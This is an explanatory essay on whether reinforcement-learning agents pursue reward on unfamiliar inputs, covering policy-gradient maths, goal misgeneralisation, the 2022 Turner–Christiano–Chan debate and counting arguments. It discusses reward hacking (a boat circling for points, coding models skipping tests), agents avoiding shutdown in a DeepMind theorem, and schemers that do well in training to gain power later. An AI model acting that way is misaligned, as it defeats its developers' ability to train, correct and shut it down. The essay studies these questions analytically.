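# Do trained reinforcement learning agents maximise reward on inputs unlike their training data?

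## Rewards, training and inputs outside the training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to train programs that play video games or steer robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems and write code. Training covers only some of the situations the finished system will meet. In new situations, the system may keep earning as much reward as it can, pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, or pursue the reward itself by whatever route the situation offers. Which of these to expect depends partly on how rewards change the system during training, which can be written as a single equation.

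### How a reward changes a policy

Researchers call the trained function a policy. It takes a description of the agent's situation and outputs a probability for each available action. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Their reward function assigns a number to each step based on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached.

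An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a mathematics problem. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* instead defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, because one transcript of a language model's work can contain several pieces that graders score separately. The return at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Many set-ups multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps, the return at the first step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81.

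The same terms apply to language models. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward might come only at the end, when a checker decides whether the answer to a problem is correct.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. The usual way to set them is stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small random sample of data, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error on that sample, moves them all a small step, and repeats the process with a fresh sample. Reinforcement learning normally moves the parameters in the direction that increases the return instead. The policy also generates its own training data by acting, so changing the policy changes the data it learns from next. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement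 Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) analyses a version that uses a single episode as the sample for each step.

The oldest and simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, makes this update for an action the policy has taken:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. The learning rate α is a positive number that sets the size of the update, and G is the return that followed the action. ln π(a | s) is the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to action a in state s. The gradient, ∇, is the list of that logarithm's slopes, one for each parameter, and moving the parameters along it raises the action's probability. Over an episode with many steps, the training program adds up one G ∇ ln π(a | s) term for each step.

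Van Roy's simplest case, a repeated choice among fixed actions, can be worked by hand. In a version with two actions, A and B, each action has a single parameter, a score called a logit. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for both actions. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The policy picks A and earns a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 1. Each logit changes by the learning rate times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of A's probability with respect to that logit. For A's logit, the slope is 1 minus A's probability, or 0.5. For B's logit, it is minus B's probability, or −0.5. The logits therefore move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73.

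If A had earned 2, the same step would have raised its probability to about 0.88. A reward of 0 would have left it unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.27. The reward's only role in the calculation is therefore to set the size and direction of the step. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its online course on reinforcement learning, shows why by deriving the update. The environment does not depend on the policy's parameters, so its terms drop out of the gradient, leaving only the slope of the policy's log-probabilities, weighted by the return.

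Training can depend on how each reward compares with past rewards rather than on its absolute size. Van Roy describes a case in which one action yields a reward of 1 with probability 96% and the other with probability 94%. Under the plain update, the policy fluctuates widely because nearly every action it tries gets a reward of 1 and so becomes more likely. Subtracting the running average of past rewards (a baseline) fixes this, and the policy settles on the better action. Adding 10 to every reward would then leave the updates unchanged.

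Nothing here requires the policy to observe its reward. The number goes to the training program, which changes the parameters, and the policy then acts with the new parameters. This observation lay behind a dispute that opened in 2022 over whether trained agents aim at reward at all. It does not close the matter, because designers can supply the reward if they wish. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy may take in its full history, past rewards included, and some planning agents even learn to predict their own reward. A policy may also infer what its grader rewards from other things it observes, such as the wording of a task. (A grader is the program, model or person whose judgement sets the reward.)

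B's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.27 although the policy had never tried B, because probabilities must add up to 1. It would have fallen just as far if choosing B would have earned 10, since an action that the policy never samples gets no reward. If A keeps earning 1, the chance that the policy chooses A the first three times is about 0.30, and by then B's probability is down to 0.13. Practical methods try to keep the policy exploring, and with enough exploration and small enough steps, the policy learns to prefer the better action in a case this simple. In a large environment, though, most possible courses of action never occur in training, so any values the reward function assigns them have no effect on the policy.

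### Two kinds of new input

In the two-action example, each action had its own parameter. A real policy uses the same network for every situation, so an update that makes an action more likely in one situation also changes the probabilities in others, including situations that never came up in training. These changes are side effects of how the network computes, and they determine what the agent does in new situations.

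How well training performance predicts performance on a new input depends on where the input comes from. Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, generates each level from a numerical seed. The standard test trains a policy on 200 levels and then evaluates it on the full range of levels that the game can generate. Most of the test levels are new to the policy, but the same generator made them, so they come from the training distribution. The score on the 200 training levels is therefore statistical evidence about the score on the rest, though it somewhat overestimates that score when 200 levels are too few for the policy to generalise well.

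An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the agent's training data. For example, the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, can change the colours of objects or shift the camera. A policy trained with fixed colours and a fixed camera has never seen such scenes, so its average training reward is weak evidence of how it will perform on them. It might still perform well, but expecting this requires other evidence, such as knowing that the network relies on objects' shapes and ignores their colours.

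Agents can fail on inputs unlike their training data in two ways. They may lose their competence and get stuck or move aimlessly, or they may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to separate these failures in experiments, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they call the second goal misgeneralisation. For example, agents in the game CoinRun ran past the coin that had earned them their reward in training.

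### Four claims about pursuing reward

"The agent pursues reward" can mean several things, which a household example helps distinguish. A company trains a robot to load dirty cups into a dishwasher. A camera inside the machine counts the cups, and the evening's count is the robot's reward. In every training kitchen, the cups were on the table, and loading them was the only way to raise the count. The company then sends the robot to a house where the cups are by the sofa and on the windowsill, and the table holds a vase and a newspaper.

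The claim that the robot will earn high reward in the new house is only about results, and we can check it by reading the count at the end of the evening. A high count would mean the robot's behaviour maximised reward, or came close. It wouldn't show what the robot was aiming for, because a robot that aims to get cups into the dishwasher, as the company intended, would reach the same count as one that aims for a high count.

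A different claim is that the robot pursues a proxy goal, meaning a goal that coincided with the rewarded one in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. A robot with the goal "clear the table" would have earned full reward in every training kitchen. In the new house, it carries off the vase and the newspaper, leaves the cups where they are, and earns no reward. If it handles the vase deftly, incompetence is a poor explanation. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a simpler example. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins, and coins are the only round gold things it ever sees. The goal "get round gold things" then earns the maximum reward throughout training, and further training on the same data won't reveal the difference.

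A stronger claim is that the robot values reward for its own sake. In the standard terms, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the count would be a terminal goal (an end in itself) rather than an instrumental goal (a means to an end). One test is to leave a photograph of forty cups within the robot's reach, at a size that would fool the camera. A robot that values the count will hold the photograph up to the camera and ignore the sofa, while one that cares about loading cups has no use for it. The trick must be new to the robot, since a robot that had stumbled on it in training might repeat it from habit.

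Even then, holding up the photograph doesn't show why the robot wants a high count. Suppose the company scraps robots with low scores, and this robot has a longer-running aim, such as rearranging the kitchen to its own plan, which it can achieve only if it stays in the house. It would then seek reward only as a means to that aim. The company could test this by convincing the robot that it will be kept whatever its count. A robot that wanted the count for its own sake would keep holding up the photograph, while one that wanted it as a means would put the photograph down and start rearranging the kitchen.

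Redwood Research discusses what it calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container and watch what it does. The hard part is convincing the AI that the offer is real. It may doubt the offer, and then its behaviour reflects what it expects from developers as much as what it values. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using "reward-seeker" for any model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval as an end or as a means.

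In the training kitchens, all of these robots load cups and earn the same reward, so testing them in more kitchens of the same kind would not distinguish them. That requires inputs on which their goals lead to different actions. If training had included many such inputs, with rewards that favoured one goal, it would already have pushed the robots towards that goal. The informative cases therefore lie mostly outside the training distribution. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about language models, noting that a well-behaved policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. Penalising bad behaviour may then change only what the reward-seeking policy believes about the grader.

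Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The fault lay in the reward function, whereas in the vase example the count was a fair measure of the job and the robot scored badly on it. Reward hacking also does not show that an agent is a reward-seeker. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a coding model can pick up a habit of marking hard tests to be skipped without reasoning about how its reward is produced. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave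 impeccably if it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

When several goals fit the training rewards equally well, which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions before others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, who argued that consistency with the training examples is never enough to single out one generalisation. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on these biases. They expect a network to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or when progress towards it shows up more often along the way. For example, "clear the table" looks easier to learn because a table is large, flat and always in the kitchen, while a dirty cup could be anywhere. That is a guess based on what humans find simple, and different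 things may be simple for a network.

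## The 2022 exchange over reward maximisation

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually describe the agent as trying to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), still believed this when he finished a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He later argued against it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Other researchers disputed his argument in the essay's comments, and the debate resumed in December 2022 in the comments on a critique of his wider research programme. One commenter there argued that training leaves only agents that pursue a plausible extrapolation of the reward, so reward-maximising agents are much more common among them than among agents picked at random.

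### Turner's two claims

Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are large neural networks, will not come to value the reward signal as their main goal. Separately, he claims that designers are wrong to read reward as a measure of how good an outcome is. When a designer rewards an agent for binning rubbish, Turner thinks the reward simply strengthens whatever in the network recognises rubbish and moves the agent towards it.

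In the update equation, reward affects only the size and direction of each step, which supports that view of reward. The prediction needs a further argument, because many such steps could still produce an agent that wants reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and would give up its task to get it. For example, a reward optimiser whose task is eating pizza would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward in its network. The dishwasher robot that holds up a photograph of cups would qualify, but earning a full count by loading cups is not enough. Turner's prediction could therefore be true even if trained agents earn as much reward as possible on most new inputs.

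Turner's argument for the prediction also starts with someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the shop is nearby" or "the slice is in front of me and I'm hungry". None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could instead start to want reward for its own sake. Turner applies this to an AI system whose trainer presses a reward button each time the system puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen the computations its network has been running, which are about rubbish and bins. If the system later learns what the button does, its training will not have strengthened plans to press it.

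In November 2022, Turner corrected the original essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying this is not true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but the equation does not specify how. The gradient of ln π(a | s) changes whichever parameters raise the action's probability, even if they had little to do with choosing it. The account of which thoughts get stronger is therefore a hypothesis about how networks change. Turner bases it on the argument that building on concepts a network already has is probably easier in training than creating new ones.

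In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO (a popular successor that restricts how far each update can move the policy). Model-free agents learn what to do without learning to predict the results of their actions. The note excludes agents that predict their own reward and search for actions that raise it. These agents are the clearest exception to his prediction.

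### What else training selects for

Turner anticipated the objection that training selects for agents that earn high reward, and so should produce agents that want reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. This example shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that aim at it, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

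His more direct answer is that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching goals and reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Turner also thinks the order of learning matters. An agent that has come to care about binning rubbish may foresee that pressing the reward button would turn it into an agent that only presses buttons, and avoid the button so that it keeps binning rubbish. This argument makes the strong assumption that the agent understands its own training fairly well before it starts to care about reward.

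Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was unconvinced. In a comment on Turner's essay, he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. He also thought that the fact that humans don't simply pursue reward was weak evidence for Turner's position, because human brains do much more than search for policies that earn reward. He considered evolution a much stronger argument for that position.

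Steve Byrnes, who models the human brain as partly a reinforcement learner, replied that agents don't explore everything. Early in training, completing the task and earning reward may go together, so an agent could come to want either. If it wants the task done and understands its situation by then, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would favour "task completion" over "reward" only if the reward function matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

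I think of this as the central disagreement in the whole exchange, and the dishwasher shows why.

 

Suppose the camera misses one cup in twenty because its handle faces the wrong way. A robot that turns the handles towards the camera earns slightly more reward than one that only loads cups, so training favours turning the handles. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that agents that learn from human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes accepted this, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less. Regularisation, for example, penalises some networks to keep the solution simple.

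### Chan's selection argument

In December 2022, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan published a critical summary of shard theory, the research programme that Turner had started with Quintin Pope. Shard theory treats an agent as a collection of learned drives, or shards, each active in certain contexts. Chan agreed that agents don't always aim at reward, but he still saw good reason to expect sophisticated AI systems to behave much as if they were hacking their rewards.

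His reason was that training tasks are becoming more varied, so fewer features of the world accompany reward in all of them. An agent that pursues an imperfect proxy for reward will therefore lose reward on some of these tasks. Because reinforcement learning favours systems that earn more reward in training, gradient descent will move the agent towards strategies that aim at a representation of the reward itself.

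In the dishwasher example, "clear the table" stops earning full reward once the company adds training kitchens with cups on the windowsill. Langosco and colleagues' experiments give this step some support, as they found that more diverse training can help game-playing agents tell the reward from its proxies. But variety rules out a proxy only if the proxy fails to earn full reward somewhere in training. If the camera always counts correctly, then "get the cups into the dishwasher" and "raise the count" both earn full reward, however many kitchens the company adds. Chan's argument therefore singles out reward only where the grader makes mistakes that an agent can find and exploit, so it still depends on Christiano's condition.

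Chan also reported a comparison by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in which treating reward as the agent's target is like using Newtonian mechanics, and treating it as a chisel that shapes the agent is like using general relativity. Chan took this to mean that treating reward as the target fails in several important ways but is a decent first approximation in most situations. The comparison is generous, because physicists know where Newton's equations fail and can calculate the size of the error, whereas nobody in the exchange could say how far an input had to be from the training data before the approximation failed.

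One objection was that developers don't want reward hacking and will design their training to avoid it. Chan replied that developers need some measure of success to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, so they select for the reward plus that second measure. Turner disagreed, because a measure used only to decide when to stop sends no gradients through the network and does little selecting. If developers train 12 copies of an agent from different random starting points and keep the best, they get at most about 3.6 bits of selection (log₂ 12), equivalent to halving the field of candidates between three and four times.

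Chan then made a weaker claim, that if developers select hard enough for something, such as human approval, they should expect agents that care about things like it. Turner replied that training on approval selects equally for every other rule that would have produced the same feedback. His example was "human approval until next year, but extremely high approval" in unfamiliar situations that involve making cheese. Turner thought it reasonable to object that such a rule is too complicated for a network to learn, but pointed out that this objection is a claim about how networks learn and doesn't follow from selection alone.

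He compared the reasoning he objected to with that of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but has seen few animals. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage, so wolves will develop them given enough time. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle. The analogy counters arguments that infer a trait from its benefits alone. How well it applies to reward maximisation depends on what the network has already learned, since a network that already represents its grader would need to change much less than the wolf.

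### The argument from plausible extrapolation

Selection could be evidence of how an agent behaves outside training if developers could select on that behaviour, but they can't observe what an agent will do in situations it hasn't met. One commenter compared this to hiring a dogsitter. The owner can't see what applicants will do alone in the house, but can reject anyone who steals during the interview. If people who steal in front of the owner also steal when the owner is out, this selects very slightly against thieving dogsitters.

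The reduction in risk might be tiny, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 10 of 100 applicants would steal from an empty house, and one of those 10 would also steal at the interview, rejecting that one leaves 9 thieves among 99 applicants. The chance of hiring a thief falls from 10% to about 9.1%. It would fall much further if most thieves stole at the interview. The size of the reduction depends on how closely behaviour at the interview tracks behaviour afterwards, which the interview can't reveal.

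Another commenter granted that gradient descent can't detect how an agent will extend a trait beyond its training, but thought that experience with trained systems offered some evidence. Agents trained to score well in Atari games do fairly well from different starting positions, and image classifiers work on pictures that weren't in their training data. The commenter concluded that trained agents would plausibly keep maximising reward, or at least something highly correlated with it. However, these examples are close to the training data. A new starting position in a familiar game is more like a new Procgen level than a moved camera.

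A sceptical commenter asked whether this meant that agents would seek reward as a means to other things. The proponent said no and explained the idea more fully. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Gradient descent selects for reward, so a trained agent acts as a reward maximiser in the situations it met in training.
2. Such an agent maximises some reward function that roughly equals the real one on the training data.
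3. Learned behaviour tends to carry over to new inputs in natural ways, so the agent's reward function is a plausible extrapolation of the real one.
4. The situations it meets after training are mostly similar enough to the training data that a plausible extrapolation still agrees with the real reward.
5. Training therefore yields agents that maximise reward in most situations far more often than a random choice of agents would.

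*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) contains a formal counterpart to premise 2. It assumes that the agent learns a goal and treats that goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. It defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behaviour on the training data is optimal, and the agent's goal is expected to come from this set. Membership depends only on the training data, so a rule with a strange clause about cheese-making can belong as easily as the real reward function. Premise 3 relies on the word "plausible" to exclude such rules, but the commenter didn't define it.

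Premise 3 also allows extrapolations other than the real reward. The proponent's own example was CoinRun, in which "go to the coin" and "go to the right" coincide in training and in similar tests. Both are natural ways to continue the training rewards, and Langosco and colleagues' agents ran right when the two goals required different actions. The argument therefore needs premise 4, which assumes that the new situations resemble the old ones, to get from a plausible extrapolation to reward-maximising behaviour. That assumption is in doubt for inputs that differ systematically from the training data. The proponent accepted part of this, saying that the correlation breaks once an agent optimises hard enough.

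### Agents that miss rewards in training

The sceptic attacked premise 1, pointing out that agents often fail to maximise reward even on their training data. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, was a big advance in its day, but its agents still died in their games. The sceptic also asked whether AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays perfectly, and saw no reason why a very capable future system would have to earn the maximum reward in training either.

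This weakens the formal version of the argument more than the informal one. If an agent dies where it could have survived and scored, its behaviour isn't optimal for the real reward function, so the strict definition excludes that function from the training-compatible set. A defender of the informal version can still say that trained agents earn far more reward than untrained ones. This is true of any successful training run, but it supports only the prediction that trained agents will also do fairly well on similar inputs. The proponent seemed content with that prediction, having said that agents would "kind of" maximise reward in testing.

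The sceptic's other example concerned rewards that an agent never finds. Suppose AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft, could trigger a glitch worth a million points by performing 300 precise actions in sequence. Gradient descent adjusts the policy using what the agent actually did, so it can't reinforce the sequence until the agent happens to perform it. With ten options at each step, a random attempt would succeed with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. A billion attempts a second for the age of the universe would raise the chance to only about 4 × 10⁻²⁷⁴.

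The proponent had limited premise 1 to the specific situations seen in training, and the agent would never have seen the glitch. But it would have seen the opening position, where the first of the 300 actions was available. Maximising the return from there would have required all 300 actions, so the agent would have failed to maximise it even in a situation it had seen many times.

A policy tries alternatives less often as it settles on strategies that work. The sceptic suggested, without checking the mathematics, that it might therefore never find the glitch, even with unlimited training. This is mathematically possible. For example, if the chance of finding the glitch in an episode starts at 1 in 1,000 and shrinks by 1% with each episode, the chance of ever finding it is at most the sum of those chances, which is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99), or 10%.

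But real training rarely relies on random play. Intermediate rewards can guide an agent towards a distant one, and Chan expected existing techniques, such as pretraining on large amounts of data, imitating human players and rewarding agents for seeking novelty, to fix many of the worst failures of exploration. A system that has read about a glitch might try it in its first few episodes. The exploration objection therefore refutes the claim that training finds the highest possible reward, but it doesn't establish how much of the available reward a well-prepared agent will find. One commenter under Turner's essay proposed limiting the claim to states that an agent easily reaches in training, where the commenter expected the agent to come close to maximising reward. The commenter's example of a state outside this limit was a Bitcoin blockchain 20 million blocks long, when the real one had about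 749,000.

### Agreement on a weak conclusion

The sceptic agreed with the conclusion that a network rewarded many times for going to the coin would probably earn more reward in deployment than a randomly initialised network, or even one with randomly chosen values. But the sceptic objected that this claim is correlational and rules out very little.

A trained network can easily earn more reward than a random one while pursuing the wrong goal. In a new house with two cups on the table and six elsewhere, the robot that clears tables would load two cups, while a robot that moved its arms at random would probably load none. The comparison with a random network also doesn't establish the absolute odds, since a thousandfold increase on one in a million is still only one in a thousand.

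The sceptic thought it roughly 2–5% likely that trained agents will end up basing their decisions primarily on something very tightly correlated with reward, such as the number in the reward register (where the computer stores it) or an abstract representation of their past reward function. The sceptic gave a probability of about 60% that agents will end up basing their decisions at least partly on reward as an end in itself. Such agents would choose the higher reward if all else were equal, as the sceptic thinks people do. The sceptic also admitted to being confused about the human case and fairly easy to persuade.

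Neither figure is the probability that an agent will earn high reward on new inputs. An agent whose only goal was to collect coins could earn the maximum reward in every new level that rewarded collecting them, but it would not count towards either figure. The proponent could accept both figures without withdrawing any claim, because he or she was predicting results, and remarked that it was unclear what the two of them disagreed about.

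They still disagreed about how to use the argument. The proponent treated agents' past success at earning reward as a reasonable guide to what they will do in tests. The sceptic wanted to base predictions on the proxies for reward that a particular training process would instil. Turner took a similar position with Chan, agreeing that the hypothesis of agents hacking their reward deserved consideration, though less than it had received. The two approaches will often predict the same behaviour on an input close to the training data. They predict different behaviour on an input where pursuing the reward and pursuing its proxies require different actions. In that case, the plausible-extrapolation argument gives no reason to favour either prediction.

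### Christiano's claim in context

The sceptic also quoted a recent claim by Christiano that was similar to premise 1. Christiano had said that we should expect an agent to maximise reward given that the episode appears in training, because stochastic gradient descent would select for that. He made the remark in a discussion of an essay by Ajeya Cotra on AI systems that might seize power to secure their rewards.

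Richard Ngo, another participant in both debates, had suggested that an agent with reward as its goal would behave oddly once deployed. It would try above all to persuade people to add the current episode to the training data, since otherwise it would get no reward. Christiano replied that training would discourage this. An agent that gave up reward to get its episode into the training data would earn less on the episodes that did appear there, so updates would push it away from doing this. In context, he was describing which trade-offs training discourages, so an undiscovered glitch in StarCraft is not a counterexample.

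In the same reply, he did make the broader claim that if developers have selected a policy that finds creative ways to earn reward across a very broad range of training situations, one of the most robust predictions about its behaviour in a new situation is that it will earn a lot of reward. But he also conceded that a policy that aims at reward may not do much better in training than a "soup of heuristics". In that case, he said, one could strongly predict which of the two gradient descent would produce only by making very uncertain claims about the details or by assuming unlimited training.

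Ngo later narrowed his position. He had been arguing only against the idea that agents would learn reward as a terminal goal that leads them to seek power over the long term. He did expect agents with other far-reaching goals to realise that maximising reward was a good way to achieve those goals, like the robot that wants a high count so that the company will keep it. Such an agent would maximise reward in training for reasons that might not apply afterwards.

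Turner's side took humans as evidence about AI systems, because people learn partly by reinforcement and care about many things besides reward. In the same discussion, one commenter thought this should shift the odds by less than 10%, because evolution shaped people in other ways too. Another estimated that if reinforcement learners usually cared about reward, the probability that humans would care about the outside world would be about 0.2. On that estimate, the human example could shift the odds by a factor of up to five (1 divided by 0.2), before any discount for the differences between brains and neural networks.

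### What Turner later revised

Turner has kept to his main argument. He continued to object when others said that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, and he challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on this point after a talk. In a later retrospective, he called the essay his most important of 2022, though he wished he had made its key lessons plainer. He had become less interested in predicting which shards an agent would form, because he no longer expected policy networks to have goals of their own. He thought the most influential systems would be language models connected to tools and supporting software.

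Turner changed his mind about where an agent's thoughts about reward might come from. In the essay, he had asked why an agent early in training would think "if binning this rubbish will lead to reward, then pick it up", any more than it would think "if binning this rubbish will lead to the wall being blue, then pick it up". Matthew Gray asked in the comments whether training would strengthen a tendency to act for reward if the network happened to contain one from the start. Turner replied that it probably wouldn't contain one, but that if it did, he would expect rewards to make it a substantial influence.

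In 2025, Turner added a note to the essay acknowledging that he had missed a possibility. Language models learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they could have thoughts about reward from the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine its reward, might well strengthen those thoughts, but he wrote that experiments were needed to find out.

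## Counting the goals that fit the training rewards

The 2022 exchange ended close to a weak conclusion, that training produces agents with the rewarded goal more often than picking agents at random would. Probability theory gives this an exact form. "Random" means nothing until someone says how to pick the agent, so let every goal an agent might end up with have a probability that ignores the training rewards. These probabilities are the prior. Let R stand for the agent having the rewarded goal, and C for its having any training-compatible goal. Suppose also that training acts like conditioning, which removes every goal outside C and scales up the others by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. The rewarded goal belongs to C, so

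P(R | C) = P(R) / P(C)

P(C) cannot exceed 1, so dividing P(R) by it never gives a smaller number. The result is larger than P(R) if the prior gives the rewarded goal some chance and the training rewards rule out at least one other goal that had a chance. Nearly every training run would meet those conditions, so it takes little to show that the rewarded goal is more likely after training than at random. But the division raises the probability of every other goal in C by the same factor, and P(R | C) can still be small.

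Suppose an agent in a game like CoinRun could have any of ten goals, and only "get the coin" and "reach the right end" fit the training rewards. If all ten goals start out equally likely, each has a probability of 0.10, and the two that fit add up to 0.20. Conditioning on the training rewards raises the probability of the coin goal from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50. Now suppose that networks of this kind learn to run right much more readily, so that the coin goal starts at 0.02, the right-end goal at 0.18, and the other eight share 0.80. The two that fit still add up to 0.20, so the coin goal rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Conditioning multiplies the probability of the coin goal by five in both cases, but in the second case there is a 90% chance that the agent's goal is to reach the right end.

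In that case, the odds between the coin and the right end were 1 to 9 before training, and they stay the same however many levels of the same kind the agent trains on. Training on levels with the coin on the left would remove the right end from C and raise the coin's probability to 1.

### New inputs that the training rewards leave open

Training can make the intended goal much more likely without making the agent's behaviour in new situations any more predictable. Suppose there are 30 situations, each with a left and a right button, and the reward function rewards one button in each. The prior gives all 2³⁰ such functions equal probability, and training covers 10 of the situations. Before training, the chance that the agent's goal matches the real reward function everywhere is about one in a billion. After training, 2²⁰ functions still fit the rewards, so the chance is about one in a million,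 an increase of 1,024 times. In each of the 20 new situations, the agent still presses the rewarded button with probability one half, because half of the remaining functions reward the left button there and half reward the right.

In this example, the rewards on new inputs are independent of the training rewards, so they can't be predicted from them. The original argument avoids this problem only through the word "plausible", which amounts to a claim about the prior. The prior has to give extra weight to functions that treat similar situations alike, and what the network treats as similar has to match what the designers had in mind.

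Even if trained agents have the rewarded goal more often than random agents do, they can earn less reward on some inputs. Suppose a corridor has a coin at the left end and nothing at the right, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. An agent that starts in the middle and moves at random gets the coin half the time, while a competent agent whose goal is the right end never gets it. With the probabilities from the lopsided case, trained agents would average 0.1 coins per episode, compared with 0.5 for agents that move at random.

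*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a short post, describes a milder loss in a grid world, where an agent scores points for apples and uses up shields when monsters attack it. Its training runs were short and full of monsters, so shields were about as useful as apples. In a longer run, the agent kept gathering shields after the last monster had gone.

### Krakovna and Kramár's shutdown theorem

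In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind applied this kind of reasoning to agents that could be shut down. They describe the world as a finite set of states, some of which the agent never visits in training, and a goal as a reward for each state. The training-compatible set again contains every goal for which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. They assume that training draws the agent's goal uniformly at random from this set.

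The agent then enters a state it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, where it collects a reward once and the episode ends. The others lead to more unvisited states, some of which the agent can return to indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramár call these recurrent states. Rewards are never negative, and the discount factor is high enough that a recurrent state's reward counts more than once in the total. If there are n recurrent states, they prove that at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least half of the goals with one recurrent state and at least 90% with nine.

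The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to shutdown and 1 to a state where the agent can stay forever, and the discount factor is 0.8. Staying is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5, which is less than the 10 for shutdown, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 50, so the agent stays.

The swap always produces a goal that avoids shutdown, because a goal that favours shutdown must give it a higher reward than any recurrent state, where the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. With n recurrent states there are n possible swaps, each of which moves the high reward to a different state. Every goal that accepts shutdown therefore has n partners that avoid it, and Krakovna and Kramár show that no two swaps produce the same partner. The swaps change only the rewards of unvisited states, so they count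 all the partners as training-compatible too.

That last step needs a condition the paper doesn't list, which is that the agent couldn't have reached the swapped states during training. Otherwise, a swap could put a large reward in a state the agent would have reached by acting differently, and the action it took would no longer be the best. Krakovna and Kramár do assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any training state. Separate game levels satisfy both conditions. The ban on negative rewards also matters. If shutting down gives a reward of -1 and staying gives -2 per step, the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down gives -2 and staying gives a total of -5, so the agent still shuts down.

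The result depends mostly on the uniform draw. Swapping the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal consistent with training, so training provides no information about the shutdown decision, as with the 20 untested pairs of buttons. The ratio would also be n to 1 without any training. Suppose there are nine recurrent states, and a goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown is 100 times as probable as each of its nine partners, perhaps because it continues a habit of obeying stop commands. Among these ten goals, the chance of avoiding shutdown drops from 90% to 9/109, or about 8%. The theorem shows that doing well in training does not determine what an agent will do elsewhere. It predicts shutdown avoidance only if we assume the uniform draw, which is one of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramár would like to see relaxed.

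### Counting arguments and their critics

Carlsmith examines a similar argument about schemers, agents that earn reward in training to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since doing well in training may serve them all, whereas an agent that wants the intended task, a close proxy or reward itself has a fairly specific goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

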